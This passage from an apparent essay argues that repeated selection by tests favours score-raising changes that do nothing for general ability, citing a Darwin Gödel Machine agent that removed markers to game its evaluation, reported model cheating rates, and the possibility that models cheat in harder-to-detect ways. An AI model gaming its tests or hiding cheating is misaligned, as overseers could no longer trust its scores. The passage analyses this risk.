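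3. Repeated selection by that test favours anything that raises the score, including changes that do nothing for general ability.
4. The scores themselves do not reveal when this has happened.
5. Therefore counting results is not enough for accepting successors to a general system.

The agent that removed the markers clearly illustrates the third and fourth premises. A defender of the first argument can reply that other tests may reveal what the first test misses. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did improve on a benchmark that was not used to select them, which would be surprising if they had learned only to game the first one. But the second benchmark also consisted of short coding tasks with prewritten tests, so the improvement is good evidence about coding and much weaker evidence about choosing a line of research.

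It is also unclear whether cheating gets worse as systems become more capable. Some of the most capable models have the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's results, so developers seem able to reduce cheating while improving other abilities. A low rate could also mean that a model cheats in ways that are harder to detect, and the published rates are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

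AlphaGo Zero became much stronger even though its rules came from outside the system. Some sceptics might still say that improvement guided by outside tests isn't really self-improvement, and *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) does count feedback from tests as an outside resource. According to its analysis, a single fixed program with the same resources could in principle compute anything that the self-modified versions can. Like Yampolskiy's proof, this limits what a system could ever compute but doesn't determine how quickly or how well it does useful work.

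The two arguments therefore disagree mainly about whether people, or the systems themselves, can keep producing tests that the next candidate cannot game. KataGo's history is discouraging here, because its developers knew which weakness they were trying to remove and could judge every game by the rules of Go, yet newly trained adversaries beat each defence. Builders of a general system would have to repair their tests without such rules, and perhaps without knowing which weakness to look for.
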